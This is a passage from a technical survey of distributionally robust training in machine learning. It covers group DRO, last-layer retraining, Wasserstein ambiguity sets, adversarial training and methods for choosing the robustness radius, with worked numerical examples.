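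MultiNLI differs because only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut helps little on most of the data. Balancing removes the shortcut by discarding more than 95% of the examples, whereas group DRO keeps all the data and weights the groups according to their losses.

Idrissi and colleagues also tuned ordinary training more thoroughly, raising its worst-group accuracy to 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had reached at most 63.7% and 47.8% with ordinary training, which means that much of group DRO's original advantage came from comparing it with a weak baseline. But the tuning depended on group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues picked the final model by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, accuracy on the worst group fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

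Retraining only the last layer takes even less computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds and tested it on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background, where its accuracy rose to 93.7%. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer, which combines the learned features into a decision, gave too much weight to the background. Their method replaces this layer with one fitted on a small dataset with groups of equal size, and only this dataset needs group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, compared with published results of 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO.

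A new last layer cannot separate features that the earlier layers have mixed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, in which nearly half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, while accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Maps of the network's internal activity showed units that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Such maps can be inaccurate, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest that a network can have high worst-group accuracy and still make some use of the shortcut.

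### Groups inferred from the data

Many datasets have no group labels, so several methods infer them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly, uses the examples it misclassifies as a stand-in for the minority groups, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. Other methods find groups by clustering. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) cluster a pretrained model's internal representations within each class and run group DRO on the clusters, which raised average worst-group accuracy on tabular data.

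Many label-free methods still use group labels to tune their settings, so their results are less impressive than they often look. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy for JTT on CelebA of 81.1% when the tuning data have group labels and 40.6% when they do not. The average accuracy is 88.0% in both cases, so monitoring only the average would not reveal the difference.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reran many methods with the same training procedure and without tuning their settings. One dataset was UrbanCars, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built with two shortcuts. Each picture shows a city car or a country car, a background and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images. The last column of the table gives earlier results for UrbanCars, collected in *UnLearning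 from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024). The methods EIIL and SPARE also infer groups. All figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | UrbanCars, earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 44.8 | 20.0 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 87.6 | 80.5 | 75.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.9 | – |
| JTT | 80.6 | 49.8 | 71.2 | 55.8 |
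| EIIL | 76.8 | 44.4 | 25.1 | 50.6 |
| SPARE | 76.4 | 45.4 | 22.9 | 76.9 |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining still improve on ordinary training in the rerun, but EIIL and SPARE barely do. EIIL and SPARE had no group labels in the rerun, whereas the earlier results relied on them for training or tuning. The comparison is not entirely fair to SPARE, because Alavi had to rebuild it from its description, and with its original optimiser it reached 32.3% on UrbanCars, which is still far below 76.9%.

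Labels for tuning are also scarce where they matter most. Sagawa and colleagues tuned on a deliberately balanced Waterbirds set and warned that a skewed set would make tuning noisier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested skewed sets, with little data and the same strong shortcut in both training and tuning. So few minority examples remained that tuning became unreliable. A tool that labels groups by clustering maps of the image regions behind each decision struggled with complex features and very small groups.

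Even a better algorithm cannot always determine from the training data which feature will stay reliable. If every waterbird in the data were on water and every landbird on land, the images would fit the rule "judge by the bird" and the rule "judge by the background" equally well. Alavi cites a general proof that two accounts of how the data arose can agree on the whole training distribution and disagree about which feature will stay reliable. The engineer has to supply that knowledge, as labels or in some other form.

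### How large the set is

Group DRO doesn't require choosing a radius, but its set of allowed distributions still has a size. Moving all the probability in Waterbirds to the smallest group multiplies the weight of its 56 images by about 86. That shift has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 85, compared with 0.51 and 1.78 for the shift from a 90/10 mix to an even one. A chi-squared ball of radius 85 would also let the opponent put all the weight on the 56 images with the highest losses, regardless of group. Group DRO can allow such a large shift because the opponent controls only the four group weights.

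The list of groups replaces the radius in determining how large a shift the model is trained to tolerate. Splitting a group in two enlarges the set of possible distributions, because the opponent can still use the old mixtures and gains new ones. With a single group, the objective is the same as in ordinary training. If every example were its own group, the objective would be the loss on the worst training example, as in robust optimisation. An engineer who decides whether to distinguish two kinds of background or twenty is therefore also deciding how large a shift to prepare for.

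The list of groups need not be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA test with a label for lipstick in place of gender, plus four irrelevant labels such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. Lipstick is a good substitute because it is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the result is weak evidence about lists that include neither the relevant attribute nor a close substitute.

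A more detailed list of groups also leaves some groups with few or no examples. In one of Alavi's tests, a network learned to tell cats from dogs using 8,000 images with four artificial shortcuts, each agreeing with the correct answer 95% of the time. The expected number of images in which all four shortcuts point to the wrong answer is 0.05, so the group that matters most is probably empty, and reweighting cannot help a group with no examples. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with group DRO and 43.6% with last-layer retraining. It reached 71.3% when Alavi replaced the shortcuts at random in every training image, which supplies the missing combinations but requires knowing how to edit each shortcut.

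### Shifts that the groups do not describe

The ambiguity set does not allow the distribution within each group to change. Suppose one in ten group B cases occurs at night, and the second classifier's 12% error on B combines a 5% error by day with a 75% error at night. Group DRO guarantees an error of at most 12% for any mix of A and B. But if B's cases are split evenly between day and night, the error on B rises to 40%, and if they all occur at night, it rises to 75%. The training objective does not account for this risk because the opponent cannot change the share of night cases within B.

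Kirichenko and colleagues ran a comparable test on real images. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images whose backgrounds had been randomly swapped, and accuracy improved markedly on objects with unusual backgrounds. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, improved only slightly, even with 45,000 retraining images. Renditions differ from photographs mostly in ways other than background, so protection against background changes helped little.

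Protection against one shift can increase the harm from another. *ExMap* (2024) reports that retraining the last layer against one of the two shortcuts in UrbanCars reduced reliance on that shortcut but increased reliance on the other. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, and Alavi explains it with a simple model that adds the weights of features pointing to the correct class and subtracts the weights of misleading ones. The decision is correct if the total is positive. Suppose the car itself has weight 1, and the background and the object each have weight 1.5. A picture with a misleading object and a normal background gets 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1, a correct decision. If the background is removed from the sum, it no longer cancels out the object, and the total falls to −0.5, a wrong decision. The total for a picture in which both mislead rises from −2 to −0.5. In this model, removing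 another shortcut can lower the total for individual groups, but it never lowers the worst total over all combinations.

Bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, showed the same pattern. Randomising the background raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. When Alavi increased the number of shortcuts in the cats and dogs test to eight and removed four, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups in which only the other four were misleading. These experiments edited images instead of reweighting groups, so the size of the effect may differ for group DRO, but they provide no evidence that robustness to named shifts carries over to unnamed ones.

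One response is to let the opponent also reweight single examples within each group. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes this method, group-conditional DRO, for cases where the named groups miss some of the misleading correlations. In the two-group example, the opponent could make night cases more common within B. The engineer must limit these weights, since otherwise the opponent could again put all the weight on the single worst example. Kim and colleagues' second method, which mixes predictions based on several subsets of the data, uses one radius to limit how far the inputs may move and another to limit how far the mixing weights may depart from equality.

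## Protection against inputs that were never seen

Kim and colleagues' limit on how far inputs may move requires a distance that lets the opponent carry training examples to new places. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance. Moving one unit of probability from a point $\xi$ to a point $\xi'$ costs $c(\xi', \xi)$, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other:

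$$W_c(Q, \hat{P}_n) = \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c(\xi', \xi)\right]$$

The transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability moves from each training example $\xi$ to each destination $\xi'$, and the resulting distribution must be $Q$. The distributions within distance $\delta$ of the training distribution form a Wasserstein ball.

Suppose the training data contain two temperatures, 20 and 30 degrees, and the deployment data contain 21 and 31. The two sets share no values, so the KL divergence between them is infinite and no KL ball of any radius contains the shift. The Wasserstein distance is 1 if the cost is the difference in degrees. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance that it exists for any pair of distributions, whether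 or not they overlap.

### Slope times radius

Suppose that a model's loss rises by 0.1 for every degree of warming, and that the radius is 1 degree. The opponent can warm every example by 1 degree, which raises the average loss by 0.1. It can also warm one example in a hundred by 100 degrees, which costs the same and raises the average loss by the same amount. No plan does better, because every degree of transport buys 0.1 of loss. If the loss has slope $L$, then

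$$\sup_{W_1(Q, \hat{P}_n) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, \xi)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, \xi_i) + L\delta$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which averages the distances moved. Order 2 averages the squared distances and takes the square root, which gives long moves more weight.

When the slope varies, the right-hand side is still an upper bound if $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* that the two sides are equal if, for example, the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate however far an example moves.

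This formula explains why some familiar methods against overfitting are distributionally robust. In linear regression, the slope of the prediction depends on the size of the weights $w$, so protection against moved inputs amounts to a penalty on large weights, which is a form of regularisation. For squared error and order 2, Liu and colleagues give the worst case as

$$\left(\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}} + \delta \lVert w \rVert\right)^2$$

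If one model has a root-mean-square error of 3 and weights of size 2, and another has an error of 3.3 and weights of size 1, ordinary training selects the first. Robust training selects the second once the radius exceeds 0.3. The penalty depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest change in any one feature, $\lVert w \rVert$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the LASSO.

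The bound is exact for linear models, but Chu (2026) points out in *Concave Certificates* that it is often much too high for neural networks. Finding a network's steepest slope is NP-hard, so in practice it can't be computed exactly for large networks. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) cites upper bounds on this slope of around a million for networks such as AlexNet, an early image classifier. With a slope of one million, a radius of one millionth adds 1 to the bound.

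Chu replaces the single slope with a curve showing how much the loss on any training example can rise when the example moves by up to $t$. The rise in the expected loss is at most the value at $t = \delta$ of the lowest concave curve on or above this one. If the loss can rise by at most $\sqrt{t}$, its slope at zero may be infinite, which makes the old bound useless, but the new bound limits the rise to 0.1 at a radius of 0.01. In a regression test on real data, a computable version of the new bound was tighter than the bound based on the steepest slope.

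### A price instead of a radius

For a neural network, nobody can search all the distributions in a Wasserstein ball directly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from a duality theorem that breaks the search into one small problem per training example:

$$\sup_{W_c(Q, \hat{P}_n) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, \xi)] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \left\{ \gamma\delta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta, \xi_i) \right\}$$

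$$\phi_\gamma(\theta, \xi_i) = \sup_{\xi} \left\{ \ell(\theta, \xi) - \gamma\, c(\xi, \xi_i) \right\}$$

The number $\gamma$ is the price that the opponent pays per unit of transport. For each example, the opponent looks for the place where the loss minus the transport bill is highest, and $\phi_\gamma$ is the value it finds there. One half of the theorem takes a single line. For any $Q$ in the ball, with $\pi$ as its cheapest transport plan,

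$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ell(\theta, \xi') - \gamma\, c(\xi', \xi)\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c(\xi', \xi)\right] \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta, \xi_i) + \gamma\delta$$

The other half says that the best choice of $\gamma$ closes the gap.

Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ and train the model to minimise the average of $\phi_\gamma$, which they call the robust surrogate. Each round of training has three steps:

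1. Draw a training example.
2. Starting from it, change the input step by step in the direction that raises the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost.
3. Update the parameters as in ordinary training, but on the changed example.

The third step needs no correction for how the changed example depends on the parameters, because at the peak the gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss on the changed example. In a simple implementation, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other methods that perturb their examples.

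In classification, Sinha and colleagues put an infinite penalty on changing a label, so the opponent moves only the inputs. A moved input keeps its old label, which is reasonable only if the move is too small to change the correct label.

### When the opponent's problem is easy

An invented example shows the effect of the penalty weight $\gamma$. Suppose the loss at distance $t$ from each training example is $0.2 + t + t^2$, and the penalty for moving an example that far is $\gamma t^2$. The adversary then maximises $0.2 + t - (\gamma - 1)t^2$. The maximum is at $t = 0.25$ when $\gamma = 3$ and at $t = 1$ when $\gamma = 1.5$. When $\gamma \le 1$ there is no maximum, because the loss always rises faster than the penalty.

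In general, let $L_s$ be the maximum change in the slope of the loss per unit of distance (2 in the example). If $\gamma$ exceeds $L_s/2$, the penalised loss curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak that simple gradient steps find quickly. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then approaches a stationary point about as fast as ordinary training does for a smooth non-convex model.

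The condition fails for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common building block at the time. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero and $L_s$ is infinite. The penalised loss can then have many peaks however large the penalty weight, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the highest one is NP-hard. They recommend smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the kink at zero with a curve.

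Smoothness helps only if the penalty for shifting the data is high enough. Sinha and colleagues trained an ELU network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found that the search for the worst-case shift was a concave problem for 98% of the training examples. When they halved the penalty to allow larger shifts, the problem was no longer concave for more than 10% of the examples. All the methods they compared scored at least 99% on unaltered test digits. Their method matched or beat the others against small perturbations but did worse against large ones.

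In large networks, $L_s$ can be very large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that a penalty above $L_s/2$ then keeps the moved examples so close to the originals that the objective is almost the same as in ordinary training. The theory of Sinha and colleagues therefore covers only weak opponents, and useful protection usually requires a penalty too low for the guarantees to apply.

### The certificate

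The duality theorem also gives a guarantee for a finished model. With high probability, and for every radius and every price at once,

$$\sup_{W_c(Q, P) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, \xi)] \le \gamma\delta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta, \xi_i) + \varepsilon_n$$

where $P$ is the true training distribution and $\varepsilon_n$ allows for the finite sample. At a price of 3, $\phi_\gamma$ in the invented example is 0.325. The certificate (without $\varepsilon_n$) is therefore $0.325 + 3\delta$. At a radius of 0.0625, the average squared distance that the opponent chose at this price, it gives 0.5125, which is exactly the worst-case loss. At a radius of 1 it gives 3.325, while the true worst case is 2.2. It still holds there, but it is loose.

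The term $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bound may be too large for practical use in security-critical settings. They offer a version without $\varepsilon_n$, computed on a test set, which covers only shifts away from those test examples. Both versions require the true maximum of each penalised loss. If gradient steps stop at a lower peak, the computed bound is too small and the guarantee does not hold.

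### Reading off the radius afterwards

Sinha and colleagues say plainly that they give up prescribing the amount of robustness. The designer sets the price, trains the model and then measures how far the opponent moved the examples on average:

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c(\xi_i^*, \xi_i)$$

where $\xi_i^*$ is the place to which the opponent moved example $i$. In the invented example, $\hat{\delta}$ is 0.0625 at a price of 3 and 1 at a price of 1.5, so halving the price makes the radius 16 times as large.

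The radius $\hat{\delta}$ also depends on the model. If training flattens the loss to $0.2 + 0.5t + t^2$, the opponent at a penalty of 3 moves each example only half as far, and $\hat{\delta}$ falls to a quarter of its previous value. A smaller radius can therefore indicate a more stable model. On the digits, the average distance at a given penalty differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for Sinha and colleagues' method.

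Training with a fixed penalty on shifts in the data is a serious limitation for a designer who has to meet a requirement. Suppose a system must withstand every shift up to a radius of 0.5. The designer can compute the certificate at 0.5 for any finished model, but the training did not target that radius. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed penalty may be optimal for some radius but far from optimal for the one the designer wants. The designer can train with several penalties and compare the results, but someone still has to justify the choice of 0.5. Statistical rules can derive a radius from the sample size, but that radius covers only sampling error. Robust satisficing avoids the choice by having the designer specify a tolerable loss instead.

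### Limits on each example and limits on the average

Standard adversarial training also perturbs each example before updating the model, but it limits the change to every single one:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\lVert x' - x_i \rVert \le \delta} \ell(\theta, (x', y_i))$$

Adversarial training protects a model against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly, to cause an error. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) treats it as training on a Wasserstein ball of infinite order, in which the distance is the longest move in the transport plan. A ball of finite order limits only an average over all the moves, so the attacker can make small changes to images that are easily misclassified and larger changes to others.

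Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and the nearest versions that it would get wrong are at distances of 1, 2, 5 and 12. If the opponent can move each image by at most 4, it can make the classifier get the first two wrong, and accuracy falls to 50%. If the limit of 4 applies to the average instead, the opponent has a total distance of 16 to use across the four images. Moving the first three takes 8, and the remaining 8 is enough to move two thirds of the fourth image's probability, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. At order 2, where long moves count for more, accuracy is 19%.

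Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, measured the same effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained to resist attacks classified 84.6% of the unaltered test images correctly. With the radius set to 8 of the 255 steps of pixel brightness, its accuracy fell to about 56% when the limit applied to each image separately, 25% at order 2 and 13% at order 1. The true worst-case accuracies may be lower, since an attack can miss some errors. Readers can therefore tell little about a model's robustness at a radius of 8 without also knowing the order.

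The order also determines which parts of the model matter. For small radii, the rise in the expected loss is the radius times the average slope at infinite order, and the radius times the root-mean-square slope at order 2. If nine examples in ten have a slope of 1 and the tenth has a slope of 10, the average is 1.9 and the root-mean-square is 3.3. At order 1, the radius is multiplied by at least 10, because the opponent can concentrate the whole shift where the loss is steepest.

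However, a low worst-case loss does not ensure high worst-case accuracy. Le and colleagues prove that under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a model that is wrong almost everywhere in the ball can have a lower worst-case loss than a model that is right everywhere. For example, suppose there are ten classes and a model assigns a probability of barely more than 10% to the correct class and slightly less to each of the others. Its prediction is right, but its loss is about 2.3. A model that assigns just under 50% to the correct class and just over 50% to a wrong one makes the wrong prediction, yet its loss is only about 0.7. Ordinary training has the same weakness. The proof relies on extreme models, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower worst-case loss also had the lower worst-case accuracy.

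### Larger networks and stronger opponents

The 2025 method of Bai and colleagues keeps the radius fixed and approximates the worst case instead. It estimates the root-mean-square slope from a tenth of the training data and uses it to divide the allowed shift among examples, moving those with steeper losses further. Bai and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 networks that earlier teams had trained with a limit per image and trained them for at most 20 more passes over the data. At order 2 and a radius of 8 brightness steps, accuracy on altered images rose by 1 to 10 percentage points, to between 51% and 58%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1 to 4 points. With a limit per image, accuracy on altered images rose for the two networks trained only on the original data and fell for the three trained with extra data.

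These accuracies are probably too high, because the attack used to measure them is not the strongest. Le and colleagues measured 47% accuracy at order 2 on their CIFAR-10 network under an attack of the same kind, compared with 25% under their own attack. The improvement from the extra training may still be real, but the published figures don't give the true worst-case accuracy.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues look for a better opponent at transport penalties where the penalised loss has many peaks. Moving each example separately can waste transport, because swapping the destinations of two examples may give the same shifted data with a shorter total distance. They prove that no such swap can improve the best plan, but that the usual method can produce plans that a swap would improve when the data have two or more dimensions. One of their remedies alternates between moving a batch of examples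 and reassigning the destinations. The other trains a second network whose mathematical form rules out plans that a swap would improve. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, the second remedy gave the strongest overall robustness.

Even with a better adversary, the training radius must still be chosen. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), robustness at a given radius on new data typically requires training with a larger radius, but too large a radius can harm performance on unaltered data.

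### What counts as a small move

The radius has meaning only in the units of the transport cost, which for images is usually a distance between pixel values. This distance is suitable for modeling an attacker whose changes must go unnoticed, but it is a poor guide to ordinary changes in the world. For example, moving a camera slightly to one side can change thousands of pixels without changing what the picture shows.

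Fog is a harder case. Suppose fog blends every pixel halfway to white. A black pixel then moves by about 128 of the 255 brightness steps, 16 times the radius in the CIFAR-10 tests. If the designer raises the limit per image to 128 to include the fog, the ball also allows every photograph to be replaced by the same uniform grey picture, because no pixel is more than 128 steps from mid-grey. A classifier can only guess at such pictures, so training against that ball is pointless.

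A limit on the average shift allows some fog at a smaller radius if the fog is rare. With a radius of 8, an order-1 ball covers this fog on up to one image in 16, and an order-2 ball on up to one in 256. Neither covers a day on which every image is foggy.

The distance is easier to interpret when the inputs are physical quantities. Sinha and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, using only the pole's angle and its rate of change. During training, an adversary nudged the pole towards worse positions. Both the robust controller and an ordinary one kept the original pole up for nearly all of the 400 steps allowed. With a pole of twice the mass, the ordinary controller lasted 150 steps on average and the robust one 334. With gravity five times as strong, the figures were 190 and 399. A heavier pole or stronger gravity changes where the pole is at the next step, much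 as the adversary did, so the small moves in training were relevant to a large change in the physics. The tests were simulated and changed one quantity at a time.

Designers can also shape the cost to fit the shifts they expect. An infinite cost for changing pixels outside a small region restricts the opponent to that region. Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues apply this idea to reconstructing images from indirect measurements, as in a CT scanner. Their opponent may change how the scanner's measurements arise from a patient's body, for example by adding noise, but not the distribution of bodies. They prove that this gives a less conservative bound than letting the opponent change both, especially when the measurements determine the image well. In their experiments on deblurring and CT, the restricted version was more robust and stable than the standard one.

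The same approach could measure fog by its density instead of by pixels. Adding fog to a photograph would then count as a small shift, while replacing the photograph with a grey rectangle would be ruled out. The designer would need a model of how fog alters a photograph. The shift to a new hospital is harder to measure because the scanner, the staff's habits and the patients all change together. The training images do not determine how much scanner noise counts as the same size of shift as a given change in the patients' ages, so the designer would have to decide.

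## What the radius means and why training data cannot fix it

Even after the designer has decided how to measure a shift, the radius still needs a value, and researchers give it two different jobs. One is to cover sampling error, the difference between the $n$ training examples and the distribution that produced them. The other is to cover distribution shift. If $P$ is the training distribution and $P_T$ the deployment distribution, the triangle inequality for the Wasserstein distance gives

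$$W_1(\hat{P}_n, P_T) \le W_1(\hat{P}_n, P) + W_1(P, P_T)$$

Only the first term on the right, the sampling error, shrinks as the data grow. Suppose the terms are 0.4 and 0.5 for a sample of 1,000 examples. A radius of 0.9 is then certain to be large enough, and with unlimited data a radius of 0.5 would be enough. A rule based only on sampling error would set the radius near 0.4 for this sample and shrink it to zero as the data grow.

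### Radii from the size of the sample

The classical rule uses a concentration bound, which limits the probability that a sample lies far from its source. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making*, sets it out. For data with $d$ dimensions and a distance $\delta$ of at most 1,

$$\Pr\left\{W_1(P, \hat{P}_n) \ge \delta\right\} \le c_1 e^{-c_2 n \delta^{\max(d,2)}}$$

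Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable failure probability $\beta$, such as 5%, and solving for the radius gives

$$\delta_n = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}$$

In one or two dimensions, halving this radius takes four times as much data. For $d > 2$ the radius shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, so in ten dimensions halving it takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much. For the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each, the factor is $2^{784}$, a number with 237 digits. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off, which the user has to assume. Guo describes the radius as safe but not necessarily tight, because it ignores how the data are arranged.

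Statisticians have found ways to keep the radius from depending on the dimension. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. For linear models, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough. Another approach requires only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best parameters as $P$, rather than $P$ itself. These radii are smaller, but they also go to zero as $n$ grows. According to the paper, most existing guarantees require this, so they support the method as a remedy for overfitting but don't cover shifts of a fixed size. A few recent results allow a fixed radius, but someone still has to choose its value.

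### Radii from held-out data

Engineers who distrust such formulas usually turn to cross-validation. They set aside part of the training data, train on the rest with several radii, and keep the radius with the lowest loss on the part they set aside. Both parts come from the training distribution. With enough data, ordinary training, which has a radius of zero, gives the lowest expected loss on that distribution, so cross-validation gives no reason to choose a positive radius.

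Choosing the radius by estimated performance on new data can give a radius of zero even when data are scarce. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, estimated this performance by the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the existing data. In one test they divided money among ten assets using 50 monthly returns. Every positive amount of robustness lowered the investor's expected utility, so the usual procedure would have selected a radius of zero. In another test, a model for diagnosing breast cancer from 569 patients' records did best with a small amount of robustness, but the gain over ordinary training was 1.1%.

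Held-out data from another hospital or year would give some information about shift, but the radius would then depend on which hospital or year the data happened to come from.

### Radii from what the past could have revealed

Economists have a third method, which starts from a decision maker who has a model of the economy and doesn't trust it. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, relate this attitude to robust control and discuss detection-error probabilities as a way of keeping the doubts within reason. The calculation goes as follows:

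1. Choose a radius and find the worst-case model within it.
2. Simulate many datasets, each as long as the historical record, from the original model and from the worst-case model.
3. For each dataset, pick the model under which the data are more likely, and count how often this choice is wrong.

An error rate of 50% means that the economist could not use the record to distinguish the two models, and a rate near zero means that the economist would almost certainly have detected the worst-case model. The economist keeps a radius at which the rate is still well above zero, say 10%.

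Suppose growth in each period is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 under the model and $-w$ under the alternative. With $n$ periods of data, the error rate is $\Phi(-w\sqrt{n}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it equals 10% when $w = 2.56/\sqrt{n}$. The economist should therefore guard against a mean of about −0.26 with 100 periods and −0.026 with 10,000. Here too, the radius shrinks toward zero as the amount of data grows.

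QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on asset prices, uses the method to reinterpret the large extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets. Earlier work it cites found that modest doubts about the model can replace very strong risk aversion. This use is sensible because investors worry that their model has been wrong all along, and a long record is evidence against that, though not against a change that has yet to happen, such as a new virus arriving at the influenza clinic.

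### Moving the centre instead

A method can also handle shift by moving the centre of the ball, and use the radius only for sampling error. In *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, Sutter, Krause and Kuhn assume that the designer knows something about the deployment distribution, for instance that the average patient age is between 40 and 45. They centre the ball on the distribution that satisfies this condition and has the smallest KL divergence from the training data.

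Suppose 20% of the patients in a study are 30 years old and 80% are 60, so the average age is 54, and we know from outside the data that the average age of the new patients is at most 45. The closest distribution that meets this limit has equal numbers of both ages, so each younger patient's record counts 2.5 times as much as before and each older patient's 0.625 times. This reweighting accounts for the shift in age, and the radius around the new centre covers only sampling error. With a fixed radius $r$, the probability that the true loss exceeds the computed worst case falls roughly as $e^{-rn}$, but the computed loss does not converge to the true loss. Sutter and colleagues therefore let $r$ shrink as $n$ grows when they want convergence. The protection depends on the quality of the outside knowledge. If the new patients also differ in some way unrelated to age, neither the new centre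 nor the small ball around it accounts for that difference.

### What the radius does under an actual shift

Most theory about robust training describes either the loss on the training distribution or the worst loss in the ball, and both kinds of bound get worse as the radius grows. Li and colleagues bound the loss under one particular deployment distribution instead. They compare the robust decision with the best decision for that distribution. Leaving out a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the excess loss is at most

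$$\underbrace{L \cdot \max(W - \delta,\, 0)}_{\text{shift left uncovered}} + \underbrace{\Lambda_\delta}_{\text{penalty}} + \underbrace{J - J_T}_{\text{gap}}$$

Here $W$ is the distance between the training and deployment distributions, and $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss under any available decision. $\Lambda_\delta$ is the amount by which an opponent with radius $\delta$ can raise the loss of the decision that is best for the training distribution. $J$ and $J_T$ are the lowest achievable losses under the two distributions, which the designer cannot influence. (Li and colleagues write the first term as $L$ times the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest member of the ball, which for this Wasserstein distance comes to the same thing.)

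Suppose $L = 3$, the best decision for the training distribution has a slope of only 1, and the shift has size 2. The first two terms then add up as follows.

| Radius | Shift left uncovered | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The bound is lowest when the radius equals $W$, the size of the shift, and this doesn't depend on the invented figures. Below $W$, an extra unit of radius takes $L$ off the first term and adds at most $L$ to the penalty. Above $W$, only the penalty changes, and it cannot fall. But the designer doesn't know $W$, so they can't find the best radius. In this example, a radius three times too large gives the same bound as ordinary training.

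A small example from the same paper shows how abruptly the decision itself can react. The designer chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $|1 - xz|$, and every training example has $z = 1$. Ordinary training chooses $x = 1$, with a loss of zero. An opponent with radius $\delta$ does the most damage by lowering $z$, which raises the loss by $x$ per unit, so the worst-case loss is

$$(1 - x) + x\delta = 1 - (1 - \delta)\,x$$

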